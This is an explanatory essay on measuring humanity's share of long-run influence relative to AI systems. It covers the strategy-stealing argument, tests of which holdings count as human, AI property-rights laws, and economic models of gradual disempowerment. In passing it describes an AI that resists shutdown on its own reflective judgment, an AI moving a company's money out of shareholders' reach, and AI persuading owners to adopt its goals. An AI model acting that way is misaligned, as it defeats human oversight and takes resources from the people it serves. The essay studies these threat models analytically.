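# Humanity's share of influence and how to measure it

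## Where the idea of humanity's share comes from

Humanity's share of influence is the fraction of all influence over the long-run future held by people rather than by AI systems with their own goals. The idea is part of an argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. According to this argument, people could lose control of some AI systems and still decide most of what happens in the long run, as long as they keep most of whatever gives influence. The argument derives one percentage from another, and whether it works depends partly on what those percentages measure, which the people who developed it mostly left open.

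Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the argument its usual form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will, in expectation, end up serving things that humans like. (An unaligned AI pursues goals of its own which the people around it do not share; an aligned AI acts on behalf of the people it serves.)

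The 99% figure refers to three different quantities over the course of the argument. It begins as a share of what somebody controls in the world today, becomes what Christiano calls "99% of the influence", and ends as a share of everything in the universe, sorted by the purpose it serves. These percentages could easily differ, so using the same figure for the first and the last requires a symmetry argument.

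### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano takes that argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In its informal version, the humans divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, the same share as the AI. If each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then all 100 parties have equal resources and equal skill, and none has reason to expect more influence than the others. Each can therefore expect 1% of the influence, so the 99 human groups together can expect 99%.

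Taylor's formal version concerns a game with n players, each of whom picks an action. A variable X stands for facts about the environment that the players do not know. The actions and X together determine the players' payoffs, which are never negative and always add up to 1 (hence "unit-sum"). The game is symmetric if swapping the players only swaps their payoffs, so that a player's payoff depends on everyone's actions, not on who the player is. The theorem is that, for any whole number k greater than 1, a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players can secure at least (k−1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever X turns out to be, given the policy of the players outside it.

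To prove this, suppose the minority has some policy, possibly a random one, for choosing its members' actions. The majority forms k−1 blocks, each as large as the minority, and each block independently draws its actions from the minority's policy. Any players left over do as they like. All k blocks, including the minority, have the same size and policy, so by symmetry they expect equal amounts. Since k equal amounts cannot add up to more than 1, the minority expects at most 1/k and the majority gets the rest. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's case.

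The theorem gives a minimum, and a majority can sometimes get far more. In one symmetric game Taylor constructs, the players who choose the most popular action split the whole prize. A majority that secretly agrees on an action chosen at random from a very long list takes nearly all of it, because outsiders rarely guess the action. The minimum also rises in steps. A coalition with 60% of the players meets the condition only for k = 2, so the theorem guarantees it just half, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed to games in which coalitions a little short of two thirds can get no more than that. Near 99%, the steps are so small that this hardly matters.

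The theorem is about shares of players, while Christiano's argument is about shares of resources, and this difference matters for measurement. Players in a symmetric game are interchangeable by definition, but resources are interchangeable only if the unit is chosen so that an AI with 1% and a group of humans with 1% have equal prospects. Money is not such a unit if a billion dollars' worth of data centres gives its owner better prospects than a billion dollars' worth of farmland. In that case, 99% of the money need not lead to 99% of anything else. Taylor raises a related difficulty. In reality, the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location, so the majority cannot simply repeat the minority's moves. It has to copy the minority's way of turning its circumstances into a strategy, and Taylor does not find it obvious how to do that.

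### What the assumption claims

Christiano calls the missing premise the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, an equally well-resourced group of humans has an analogous one that gains similar flexible influence. The name refers to a proof technique in game theory in which one player borrows the other's supposed winning strategy. The assumption looks most plausible for accumulating resources. If an unaligned AI makes money by some scheme, an aligned AI can run the same scheme and put the proceeds in a different bank account. Some strategies can be copied in only one direction. For example, a majority can copy a minority's strategy of working with those who share its values, but the minority can't gain as much by copying the majority.

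Humans need capable aligned AI to do any of this, and Christiano considers failure to build it the most important way the assumption could break down. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he defines alignment narrowly, calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that mistakenly buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because the definition covers only motives, not knowledge or ability. For the assumption to hold, aligned systems must also be roughly as good at gaining influence as unaligned ones.

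*Flexible influence* is influence over the future whose holder can decide later what to use it for. Christiano insists on the word "flexible" because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. Money in the bank is flexible in this sense, unlike a finished monument. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the assumption, observed in the comments on Christiano's essay that people, himself included, shift between the assumption as stated and a stronger version in which gaining flexible influence also leads to an acceptable outcome. Only the stated version is about shares, and humanity could have 99% of the influence and still waste it.

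### Why a share, and not an amount

Christiano thinks in terms of shares because, in his view, the long-run outcome depends roughly on which outcomes are possible and how much weight each set of preferences carries in choosing among them. He expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient outcomes, meaning ones that no change could improve for everybody, because otherwise they would all want the change, though he grants that bargaining can fail. That leaves only the choice among efficient outcomes. He thinks facts about distant stars mostly determine what is possible. Settling space sooner would bring in more resources, but human decisions shift the timetable by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. Present actions therefore matter mainly by changing the relative weights of different preferences or by causing extinction. Because the weights are relative,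 one party's gain is another's loss.

A party can grow richer while its share of influence shrinks. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, an essay that Tom Davidson worked on, quotes Christiano comparing AI to a rising China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless conflict follows. He says AI would probably raise humans' absolute wealth too, but humans also care about "our fraction of influence over the future". In a footnote, the essay expresses some doubt about why the fraction should matter more than the amount. It suggests that resources are finite and influence is zero-sum, so the fraction determines the amount. This answer is reasonable for the very long run, when there may be nothing left to expand into, but weaker for a growing economy.

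*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) considers whether shares of influence last. It describes a simple model in which whoever controls today's resources also controls what those resources produce. If everyone reinvests everything, someone who starts with 1% of the world's resources keeps 1% as the total grows. Christiano called the model "empirically untenable" as an account of history. People have been the most important resource, and no one can own the next generation or fix its values. Also, the owner of 1% of all capital receives only about 0.3% of world output, because capital earns about 30% of output and most of the rest goes to wages. Machine labour, by contrast, can be owned, and its owners may be able to choose its values. Christiano therefore thought it plausible, though far from certain, that the arrival of machine intelligence would freeze the distribution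 of influence for a very long time. If it did, the shares held at that time would matter more than any earlier ones.

He thinks the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, provided one then looks for where it fails. He lists eleven ways it may fail, including that humans may save less of their wealth for the future than an AI would, and that a minority may threaten destruction to get a larger share. He also thinks the argument overlooks that a large human majority can stop a minority from doing harm without copying its strategy.

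### Starting from 100%

In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, Mark Xu uses "power" to mean, roughly, flexible influence over the future, and says that humanity now has all of it. An existential catastrophe from AI would then mean that humanity's share falls from 100% to about zero. For that to happen, Xu says, humanity must first hand over some power by mistake and be unable to get it back, like an investor who puts money into a Ponzi scheme. The AI must then use that power to grow its own faster than humanity does.

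Xu illustrates the second step with two investors who start with $50 each. One doubles the money every year and the other triples it. After ten years the slower investor has $51,200, over a thousand times the original stake, but only 1.7% of the combined wealth. The strategy-stealing argument is meant to rule out such a loss of share. If humanity has lost 10% of its power, it splits the remaining 90% into nine equal parts, and each part copies the AI, so humanity keeps its 90%.

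Xu treats power as relative to other actors. Humanity can therefore hold 100% of it today while using almost none of the universe, because it has no rivals. Xu also notes that the unit of power may not be the same for everyone. If all humans died, an AI's power might increase but humanity's would not, so the two sides can disagree about which events count as gains.

Taylor, Christiano and Xu all change their words between the start of the argument and the end.

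| Work | What the starting share counts | What the final share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | players in a coalition | payoffs in the game, also called "power" and a fraction of the universe |
| Christiano | the world's resources | influence, then the universe's resources by the purpose they serve |
| Xu | power | power, then the potential value of the future |

Each change of wording adds an assumption. When Xu says that half the power would let humanity achieve half the potential value of the future, he assumes that value rises in proportion to power. The symmetry argument does not establish this. The looseness does little harm in an informal essay, but it matters once somebody wants to check whether humanity has kept its share.

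### Four choices behind every share

Humanity's share is the amount of some unit that humanity has, divided by the total. Computing a share and judging whether humanity has kept it requires four decisions.

*Attribution* is the rule that decides whether a holding or a decision counts as human. For example, a pension fund's money may legally belong to the pensioners while an AI manager chooses every investment. In a 2014 essay, Christiano says that values control a resource when the resource is being applied in their service. By that rule, the fund counts as human if the manager uses it to serve the pensioners' values, regardless of who legally owns the money.

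The *unit* is the quantity used to measure influence, such as money, computing power, energy or votes. The symmetry argument works only if equal amounts of the unit give their holders equal prospects, and no familiar unit obviously meets that condition.

The *total* is the denominator of humanity's share. It might cover only what humans and AI systems now hold, or include stars that nobody has reached. It can also shrink as the parties compete for it. Wei Dai, in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* (2026), imagines two players who each own half of one galaxy and burn resources in a race for a second. In equilibrium, each burns a quarter of a galaxy and they split the second evenly, which leaves each with three quarters of a galaxy. Each still has 50% of what remains, but only 37.5% of the two galaxies that existed at the start. Ryan Greenblatt,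 replying to Wei Dai, doubted that a real race would burn much, because a tiny fraction of available resources may be enough to send out vast numbers of probes at close to the highest possible speed. If he is right, each party's share of what remains would be close to its share of what existed at the start.

Finally, the *date* matters because a later share means little without a *baseline* to compare it with. A baseline can be the share at some date or the share in an imagined alternative course of events. Suppose that humanity mistakenly hands half its power to an unaligned AI and from then on copies the AI's strategies perfectly. Humanity has lost half its share if we measure from the day before the mistake, as Xu would, but it has kept all of the share it had left if we measure from the day after, where Christiano's version of the argument starts.

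## Whose holdings count as human

People who argue about humanity's share rely on one of three tests for which holdings are human, usually without saying so. The *title test* counts a holding as human if a human legally owns it, directly or through shares in a company. The *command test* counts it as human if some human could redirect it, even if nobody ever does. The *values test*, which Christiano adopted in 2014, counts it as human if it serves what people want. The values test has two versions, because what people want now may differ from what they would want after thinking longer and learning more.

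Christiano's argument changes its test for which holdings count as human, as well as its units. At the start, holdings count as human if people own or control them, and by the end they count if they serve human values. This change is justified only if people use what they control to get what they want.

### Four cases

Suppose an aligned AI earns money for its user and keeps it in an account in the user's name. The money easily passes the title and values tests. It also passes the command test, unless the AI would refuse an order it thought was a mistake, as even an aligned AI might.

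A company that an AI runs is harder to classify. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a small example in San Francisco, where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff of a shop called Andon Market. A much larger company of this kind might have human shareholders who never intervene. They own it, so it passes the title test. Whether it passes the command test depends on what would happen if they tried to dismiss the AI. The AI might step aside, or it might already have moved the money out of their reach, and the share register and accounts could look the same in both cases until somebody tried. The values test depends on what the company does with its resources. Paying dividends is some evidence that it serves the shareholders, but an AI with its own goals might also pay them to keep the shareholders quiet.

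A landowner might talk with an unaligned AI for months, sincerely adopt its goal and devote her land to it. She still owns the land, could still put it to another use, and is using it for what she now wants. Only the reflective version of the values test could exclude her land from the human share, and only if she would have rejected the goal after thinking it through without the AI's influence.

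The last case is descendants who are uploads (computer programs that reproduce the workings of particular human brains) or who have heavily engineered bodies and minds. All three tests use the word "human" without defining it. A definition based on descent includes these people, but one based on resemblance to present humans may not. For uploads, the title test also depends on whether the law recognises them as persons.

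| Case | Title | Command | Values served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI's bank account | human, if in a person's name | human, if the AI obeys orders it thinks mistaken | human |
| AI-run company with passive shareholders | human | unknown until somebody gives an order | human only if the company works for what people want |
| Person whom an AI has persuaded | human | human | human by present wishes; by reflective wishes, only if the person would still endorse the goal |
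| Uploaded or altered descendants | human if they count as human and can legally own property | human if they count as human and could redirect the holding | human if their wishes count as human wishes |

### What an AI can own

AI systems have no legal rights or duties and are the property of the companies that make them, as the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). An AI cannot make an enforceable contract, and if somebody pays it, its owner may take the money.

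Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, 2026). Legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026). An Ohio bill would expressly bar AI systems from owning property or leading a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

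These laws may also affect uploaded humans. As filed, the Tennessee bill denied the status of "person" to software programs and computer hardware as well as AI, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus in *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Under that wording, an uploaded human could not own anything in Tennessee.

Where an AI cannot own property, the title test cannot measure whether humanity has kept its share, because nothing the AI does can lower the figure. An unaligned AI could run every farm, factory and power station on Earth, and humans would still hold 100% as long as the ownership registers stayed the same. Theft would not change this either, because a thief generally gains no title to stolen goods.

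Two governments have considered changing the rules. Quinn reports that Delaware has a draft law for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" with an AI agent as its legal manager, but that nobody had introduced it in the legislature as of November 2026. Stan (2026) writes in *Delaware AIC* that the company would let the agent, under state supervision, sign contracts, own property and be sued. If a person owned the company, its assets would still pass the title test.

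Argentina's government went further in a bill it sent to Congress in May 2026. The bill would create a "non-human corporation" that can hold assets and needs no human shareholders, as The Next Web explains in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). A human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, but this liability would not make the promoter an owner. In August the government retreated and agreed to require a responsible person in every automated company, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The bill was then still before the Senate, El Día reported in *Reformar las reformas* (2026).

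The title test would not settle how to count the assets of a company without shareholders, because they would have a legal owner but no human behind that owner. The same problem already exists on a smaller scale with charitable foundations, which have no shareholders, and national parks, which may belong to a state. Counting these assets as human because humans run the foundation and the state amounts to using the command test. Under that test, the assets of a company run by an AI would not count as human.

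### Proposals to give AIs property

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them, in order to keep humans safe. In their model, humans and an AI with different goals each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

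Enforceable contracts also let the two sides repeat a small trade indefinitely, each gaining 3 every time. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a surprise attack, so peace is the better choice. The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This is true only if the parties are patient. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series never adds up to more than 5,000. With one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year.

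If the payoffs stand for holdings, humans have half the total after either a mutual attack or 1,667 trades, but they have five times as much after the trades. They would have 100% of the total after a successful surprise attack on the AI, but slightly less in absolute terms than after the trades.

The argument requires AIs to keep finding something worth buying from people. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could keep its value even if AIs become better than people at every task. An AI short of computer chips, for example, might pay humans to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable. They concede that this fails if the AI is short of energy, which humans also need, because it would then have reason to seize the power supply and let people starve.

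Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs that own property have a stake in the security of property in general. An AI that helped to seize human wealth would have to worry that its own property would be seized next, and the economy would suffer as others stopped investing. Assadi suggests that the other American states leave Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars, alone for similar reasons, although they could easily win a war against it. On this view, humans could live safely off their investments even after their labour had lost all value.

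Assadi says that the argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, since it would have no other owners to fear, or if AIs coordinate so well that they can rob humans without endangering one another. He gives a 5–10% chance to the kind of rapid software self-improvement that might produce the first situation. The second seems harder to rule out, because AIs would need only a rule that protected their own property but not humans' property, and confidence that other AIs would follow it.

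Either proposal would lower the measured human share on the day it took effect. Suppose an AI has earned a million dollars and its owner lets it spend the money freely. The day before, the money legally belongs to the owner, who can take it back, so it passes the title and command tests. The day after, it fails the title test, and it also fails the command test unless the AI would hand the money over when asked. The values test gives the same result on both days, because it counts the money as human only if the AI is spending it for people rather than on goals of its own. Economic models in which AIs own capital therefore assume a change in the law as much as a change in who serves whom.

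The difference matters most for aligned AIs. Assadi expects AI property rights to encourage companies to solve alignment, because a company could recover its training costs only from AIs that chose to hand over their wages. Until the AIs handed them over, those wages would fall outside the human share under the title test, even though the AIs meant to give them to people.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) expect that giving AI almost any rights, including the right to run companies without humans, would lead step by step to human disempowerment. They want the law to require that natural persons control AI systems. They could agree with Salib, Goldstein and Assadi that the human share would fall on the first day, but the dispute is over whether it would keep falling. Salib and Goldstein's model does not settle that question, because it assumes that the gains from each trade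 are equal.

### Losing share through persuasion

Christiano describes how, if an aligned AI defines its values as "whatever Paul wants", an opponent can redirect everything the AI controls without touching the AI, by changing what Paul wants. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and persuades the owners of another 9% to adopt its goals. Humans still own and command 99%, but if the persuaded owners would reject those goals on reflection, the share that serves human values has fallen to 90%.

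People could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but Christiano expects many to be unwilling to do this. He is more worried that some goals are easier to spread than others. People might be easier to win over to a simple creed, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, than to a subtle set of values, and those with subtle values could not persuade others in the same way.

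However, people who change their minds because they have learned something have not lost influence. Christiano endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation, but he would not endorse an argument that a machine had found by brute-force search for whatever would convert its listener. Measuring losses from persuasion requires separating these two kinds of influence, which requires a view about what people would want on reflection.

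### Present wishes or reflective ones

Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed about this in the comments on Christiano's essay, partly over how to treat spending. Christiano imagines an AI that starts with 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of them to influencing the future, while humans devote only a tenth of their 99%. The AI could then end up with about 10% of the influence. He suggests counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. Humans then start with about 91%, not 99%, so ending up with about that share is no loss. Dai called this "too glib". If people would on reflection wish they had cared more about the long term, the missing 8 points are a real loss, even though everyone used their resources as they wanted at the time.

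Dai also saw a conflict between obeying people and competing on their behalf. An AI that defers to its user's present wishes will also defer to the user's mistakes, which an unaligned AI can exploit. Christiano answered that he meant something closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", read as the user would understand it on reflection. He was not thinking of narrow instructions such as starting a car company. Another commenter objected that people often change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that follows the reflective wish may leave the actual user unhappy.

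Dai's hardest case was an AI that concludes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and so resists being switched off. If the AI is right, its resources count as human under the reflective values test but not under the command test. Christiano accepted that "staying in control" should itself be understood as people would understand it on reflection, but thought there might be good reason to make AIs accept correction anyway, in case they misjudge what people want.

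Reflective wishes are a problem for measurement because nobody can observe them. In Dai's case, the AI's own forecast would determine whether its holdings counted as human, so a bad forecast could lead to an overstatement of humanity's share. Christiano grants that no definition of people's "actual preferences" is available to check such a forecast against. He also grants that reflection can go wrong, for instance by producing a later self whose values oppose those of the person who began it. Anyone who bases the share on reflective wishes therefore has to specify the process of reflection and who carries it out, and two people who specify it differently can get different shares from the same holdings.

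## Wealth as the measure

Once a rule determines which holdings are human, they can be added up in money, the usual unit for combining different kinds of things. Humanity's *wealth share* is the market value of everything humans own minus what they owe, divided by the same figure for all owners.

The argument for measuring influence by wealth is that assets can be exchanged. A forest, a patent and a chip factory are very different things, but each has a price, and its owner can sell it and buy something else. The symmetry argument requires that holders of equal amounts have equal prospects, and wealth comes closer to this than most units. Even if data centres have better prospects than farmland of the same value, a farmer can sell the land and buy data centres, as long as somebody will pay the current price. Wealth is also flexible in Christiano's sense.

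Influence can also turn into wealth. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a chance to change the world is also a chance to get rich, because people would pay you to make the change or to refrain from making it. If influence were always sold this way, wealth would eventually reflect all of it, but wealth does not capture the influence of a judge who refuses bribes or an AI that will not sell its cooperation.

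Wealth figures usually leave out future wages, which are many people's main asset. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and that capital has historically earned 20% to 40% of income in developed countries. Suppose that AIs owned half of all capital, that capital earned 30% of income, and that humans earned all the wages. Humans would have 50% of the wealth but 85% of the income. If machines then replaced all labour, the human share of income would fall to 50%, while the human share of wealth would stay at 50%. The wealth share is therefore a better guide to who would receive income after full automation than to who receives it now.

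### Whose preferences count

Under certain conditions, a party's wealth share equals the weight of its preferences. Suppose a planner divides a fixed total C among several parties, and party i gets a benefit of ln cᵢ (the natural logarithm) from receiving the amount cᵢ. The planner gives party i the weight aᵢ, where the weights add up to 1, and chooses the amounts that maximize the sum of aᵢ ln cᵢ.

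An extra unit for party i adds aᵢ/cᵢ to the sum, because the slope of ln c is 1/c. At the best division, aᵢ/cᵢ must be the same for every party, because otherwise the planner could raise the sum by moving resources from one party to another. If the common value is λ, then cᵢ = aᵢ/λ. The amounts add up to C and the weights to 1, so λ = 1/C and cᵢ = aᵢC. A party with a weight of 0.99 therefore gets 99% of the total. Conversely, if humans have 99% of the total, a planner who gave their preferences 99% of the weight would choose that division.

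The economist Takashi Negishi's 1960 paper *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* proves that the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities. Each consumer's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, which is how much an extra dollar is worth to them. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, so the weights are proportional to wealth, as Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on work by the economist Elizabeth Stanton points out.

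Economists often use these *Negishi weights* in climate models that divide the world into regions. Maximising the unweighted sum of everyone's utility in such a model would mean moving money from rich regions to poor ones, because an extra dollar does more good in a poor region. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) explains that the weights remove this effect by giving more weight to rich regions' utility. The weights measure how much the existing distribution favours each party, which does not show that the distribution is fair.

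The match between wealth and weight depends on utility being logarithmic. More generally, if the value of an extra unit to each party is proportional to 1/c^γ, the weights are proportional to c^γ. A higher γ means that extra units lose value faster as a party gets more. If humans have 99% of the resources, their preferences have 99% of the weight when γ is 1 (the logarithmic case), 99.99% when γ is 2, and only about 91% when γ is one half. When γ is 0, an extra unit is worth the same however much a party already has, and both sides have equal weight regardless of their wealth.

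That last case could matter for AI, since a system that wants as many paperclips as possible may value the trillionth as much as the first. If humans were like this too, a planner with equal weights would be indifferent between every possible division, so we could not infer who gets what from the weights. Even with logarithmic utility, the weights depend on the scale chosen for each party's utility. Doubling the AI's utility function halves its weight without changing anything in the world. In these cases, wealth still determines what each party can buy, but a wealth share of 99% no longer means that human preferences count for 99%.

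Negishi's proof also assumes that consumers care only about what they themselves consume. This is reasonable for food and perhaps for galaxies, but not for a question like whether to allow AIs to copy themselves freely, because everybody has to live with the same answer. The proof also assumes there are no increasing returns to scale, but Trammell and Patel expect large investors to keep earning better returns than small ones. Finally, it assumes that everyone takes prices as given, but humans who owned 99% of everything and acted together could set prices, and might get more than 99% of what they wanted.

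### Whose beliefs count

A second exact result, about forecasts, comes from *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012), which studies a market where people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Every trader follows the *Kelly rule*, betting the fraction of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. A trader who thinks the event has probability p, and sees a lower price m, bets the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) on it. If the price is higher than p, the trader bets against the event using a matching formula.

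Under this rule, a trader with a share wᵢ of all the money and a belief pᵢ wants to buy wᵢ(pᵢ − m)/(m(1 − m)) contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales must balance, so the sum of wᵢ(pᵢ − m) must be zero. Since the wealth shares add up to 1, the market price m equals the sum of wᵢpᵢ, which is the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth.

For example, suppose humans have 99% of the money and think an event has a 20% chance, while an AI with the other 1% thinks the chance is 90%. The price is 20.7 cents, barely above the humans' estimate. The AI stakes about 87% of its money. If the event happens, each side's wealth is multiplied by the probability it gave divided by the price, so the AI's share rises from 1% to about 4.3%. If it doesn't, the AI's share falls to about 0.13%.

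These changes follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, with each trader's share of the wealth treated as the probability that this trader is right. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who began with equal wealth and never changed their minds. The price still closely tracked how often the event had happened, because money moved from the bad forecasters to the good ones.

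In such a market, humans could lose their share just by being slightly worse at predicting events. Suppose each event has a 60% chance of happening, and the AI knows this but humans think the chance is 50%. An AI that starts with 1% of the money can expect to catch up with humans after about 228 independent bets.

People can protect themselves by betting less, but this reduces their influence on the price. Someone who stakes a tenth of the Kelly amount influences the price as much as a full Kelly bettor with a tenth of the money. If humans with 99% of the wealth bet this way and the AI bet the full Kelly amount, human beliefs would have about 91% of the weight in the price. Wealth therefore measures influence on the price only if everyone bets the same fraction of the Kelly amount.

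The result also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on prices, which is unrealistic for anyone who owns most of the money, and that they learn nothing from the price. Fully rational traders might not bet at all, since in theory the price already reflects at least as much information as any one of them has. More importantly for measuring influence, a price is a forecast, so moving it changes an outcome only if somebody acts on it. A market also cannot weigh everyone's beliefs about whether property will survive, because nobody could collect on a bet that it won't.

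### How a share shrinks without theft

Humanity's share of wealth can fall a long way even if all property rights are respected and every trade is voluntary. The simplest cause is unequal saving. In Christiano's example, humans devote only a tenth of their 99% share to the future, and the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. Wei Dai was not sure it would happen only once, and thought even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

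The loss happens only once if both sides reinvest equally from then on. If humans keep spending a larger fraction of their returns than the AI does, their share of wealth falls every year. Suppose both earn 5% a year, but humans spend three fifths of their returns while the AI reinvests everything. Human wealth then grows by 2% a year and the AI's by 5%, so the ratio of human to AI wealth is multiplied by 1.02/1.05 each year. Starting from 99 to 1, the two are equal after ln 99/ln(1.05/1.02) years, or about 159.

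| Years from the start | Human share of wealth | Human wealth, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 96% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 85% | 7.2 |
| 159 | 50% | 23 |
| 200 | 23% | 52 |
| 300 | 1.6% | 380 |

Humanity's share of wealth seems to barely change in the first fifty years, and people keep getting richer throughout. Only the gap in growth rates affects the share, so faster growth on both sides can bring parity much sooner if it widens the gap. If human wealth grew by 20% a year and AI wealth by 50%, the two would be equal after about 21 years.

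Trammell and Patel explain why gaps like this may matter more in future than in the past. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about history. Machines have needed workers, so when the rich accumulated more machines, the return on each machine fell and wages rose. Once machines can operate without workers, that correction disappears, and small differences in saving and returns can accumulate for as long as property lasts.

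They see three further changes. The best investments are increasingly closed to the public, as private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Inheritance will matter more, because people who squander a fortune will have no wages to rebuild it. And trusts that limit what heirs can spend will grow richer relative to everyone else. American foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if investments returned many times as much.

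Investors' approach to risk also affects who ends up with the wealth. Trammell and Patel note that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, those who invest roughly by the Kelly rule will eventually own almost everything, with probability approaching 1. They conclude that most wealth will end up with those who start out richest, save the most, invest closest to the Kelly rule and are best at binding themselves and their heirs to this behaviour.

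Trammell and Patel's argument is about rich and poor humans, but it applies equally to humans and AIs. Humans start out richest. An AI might be more patient, since it has no children who might spend the money, and Trammell and Patel observe that AIs may find it easier to commit to a policy. It is harder to predict who would earn higher returns. They expect everyone to use AI advisers, so that investors with the same budget for advice get equally good advice. Large investors would still do better than small ones, and an AI with 1% of the world's wealth might be a single investor, whereas humans are billions of separate ones.

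Some remedies for inequality among people would make this problem worse. Trammell and Patel suggest a legal minimum on spending, which would stop the most patient savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. If the rule covered people but not AIs, it would also lower the human share. In *Dos Capital*, a critique of their essay, Zvi Mowshowitz raises a similar worry about policies built around consumption, since AIs do not consume in the usual sense. He points out that their argument assumes, without saying so, that humans remain the main owners of capital. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied to the essay that AIs will probably own the capital and that the human share will fall to roughly zero.

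Kulveit relied on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* by Beren Millidge, who expects the human share to shrink even in a peaceful market economy. Owning today's assets does not guarantee owning tomorrow's, as landowners discovered during the Industrial Revolution. Buying a little of everything does not solve this, because much of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders cannot easily invest in, and some of these need little outside money. Even if humans owned all the capital and rented it to AIs, the AIs could build up savings unless the owners charged each one the most it could pay. Setting that rent requires knowing how much each AI can earn from the capital, and in a rapidly changing economy the AI would know this better than the owner.

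Millidge argues that even small losses would erode the original owners' share of wealth. If 1% of the value they hold passes to newcomers in each round of growth, their share halves in about 69 rounds. He thinks the real loss is much greater, and that the original owners probably capture less than half of the value. But this arithmetic assumes that value flows only from humans to AIs. If AIs also lost 0.1% of their wealth to humans in each round, the human share would settle at about 9%. Whether the share goes to zero therefore depends on whether humans keep any source of income from AIs, which Millidge leaves open.

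### A human economy beside an AI economy

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a "dual economy" in which humans and AIs respect each other's property and both accumulate capital. In its model, producing anything takes both physical capital, such as factories, robots and computers, and thinking, by humans or AI, and neither is much use without the other.

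Before transformative AI (AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans), human thinking is the scarce input, so people earn a large part of total income. Afterwards, AI can supply as much thinking as the available machines can run, so machines become the scarce input. In the long run, the shares of income going to human labour and AI software both fall towards zero, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the physical capital.

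At first people own the AI and receive what it earns. In the dual economy the AI controls its own earnings, either because its managers gave it control under competitive pressure or because it took control itself, and it can use them to buy machines. The early years may be its best opportunity, since the income share of AI software may rise sharply before machines become the bottleneck. Growiec and colleagues expect the AI-owned fraction of physical capital to approach 100% from then on, even though nobody takes anything from humans.

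The human share vanishes in the dual economy because human-owned machines stay in a slow-growing economy that runs on human thinking and perhaps simple AI tools, while the AI economy grows without them. Human labour becoming worthless would not be enough to cause this. If humans owned 60% of the machines, leased them to AI firms at the going rate and reinvested as much as the AIs did, they would keep their 60% indefinitely. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave people's saving and the structure of markets unspecified, so they do not derive the separation between the two economies. It might arise from the obstacles to investment that Millidge describes, or because AI firms prefer to finance themselves.

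Inequality among humans might fall even as humanity's share of the world's wealth approaches zero. After the initial shock, people would live in a fairly stagnant economy where human work still counts, and wages are more evenly spread than capital. A government that tracked the distribution of wealth among its citizens would therefore see improvement during this decline.

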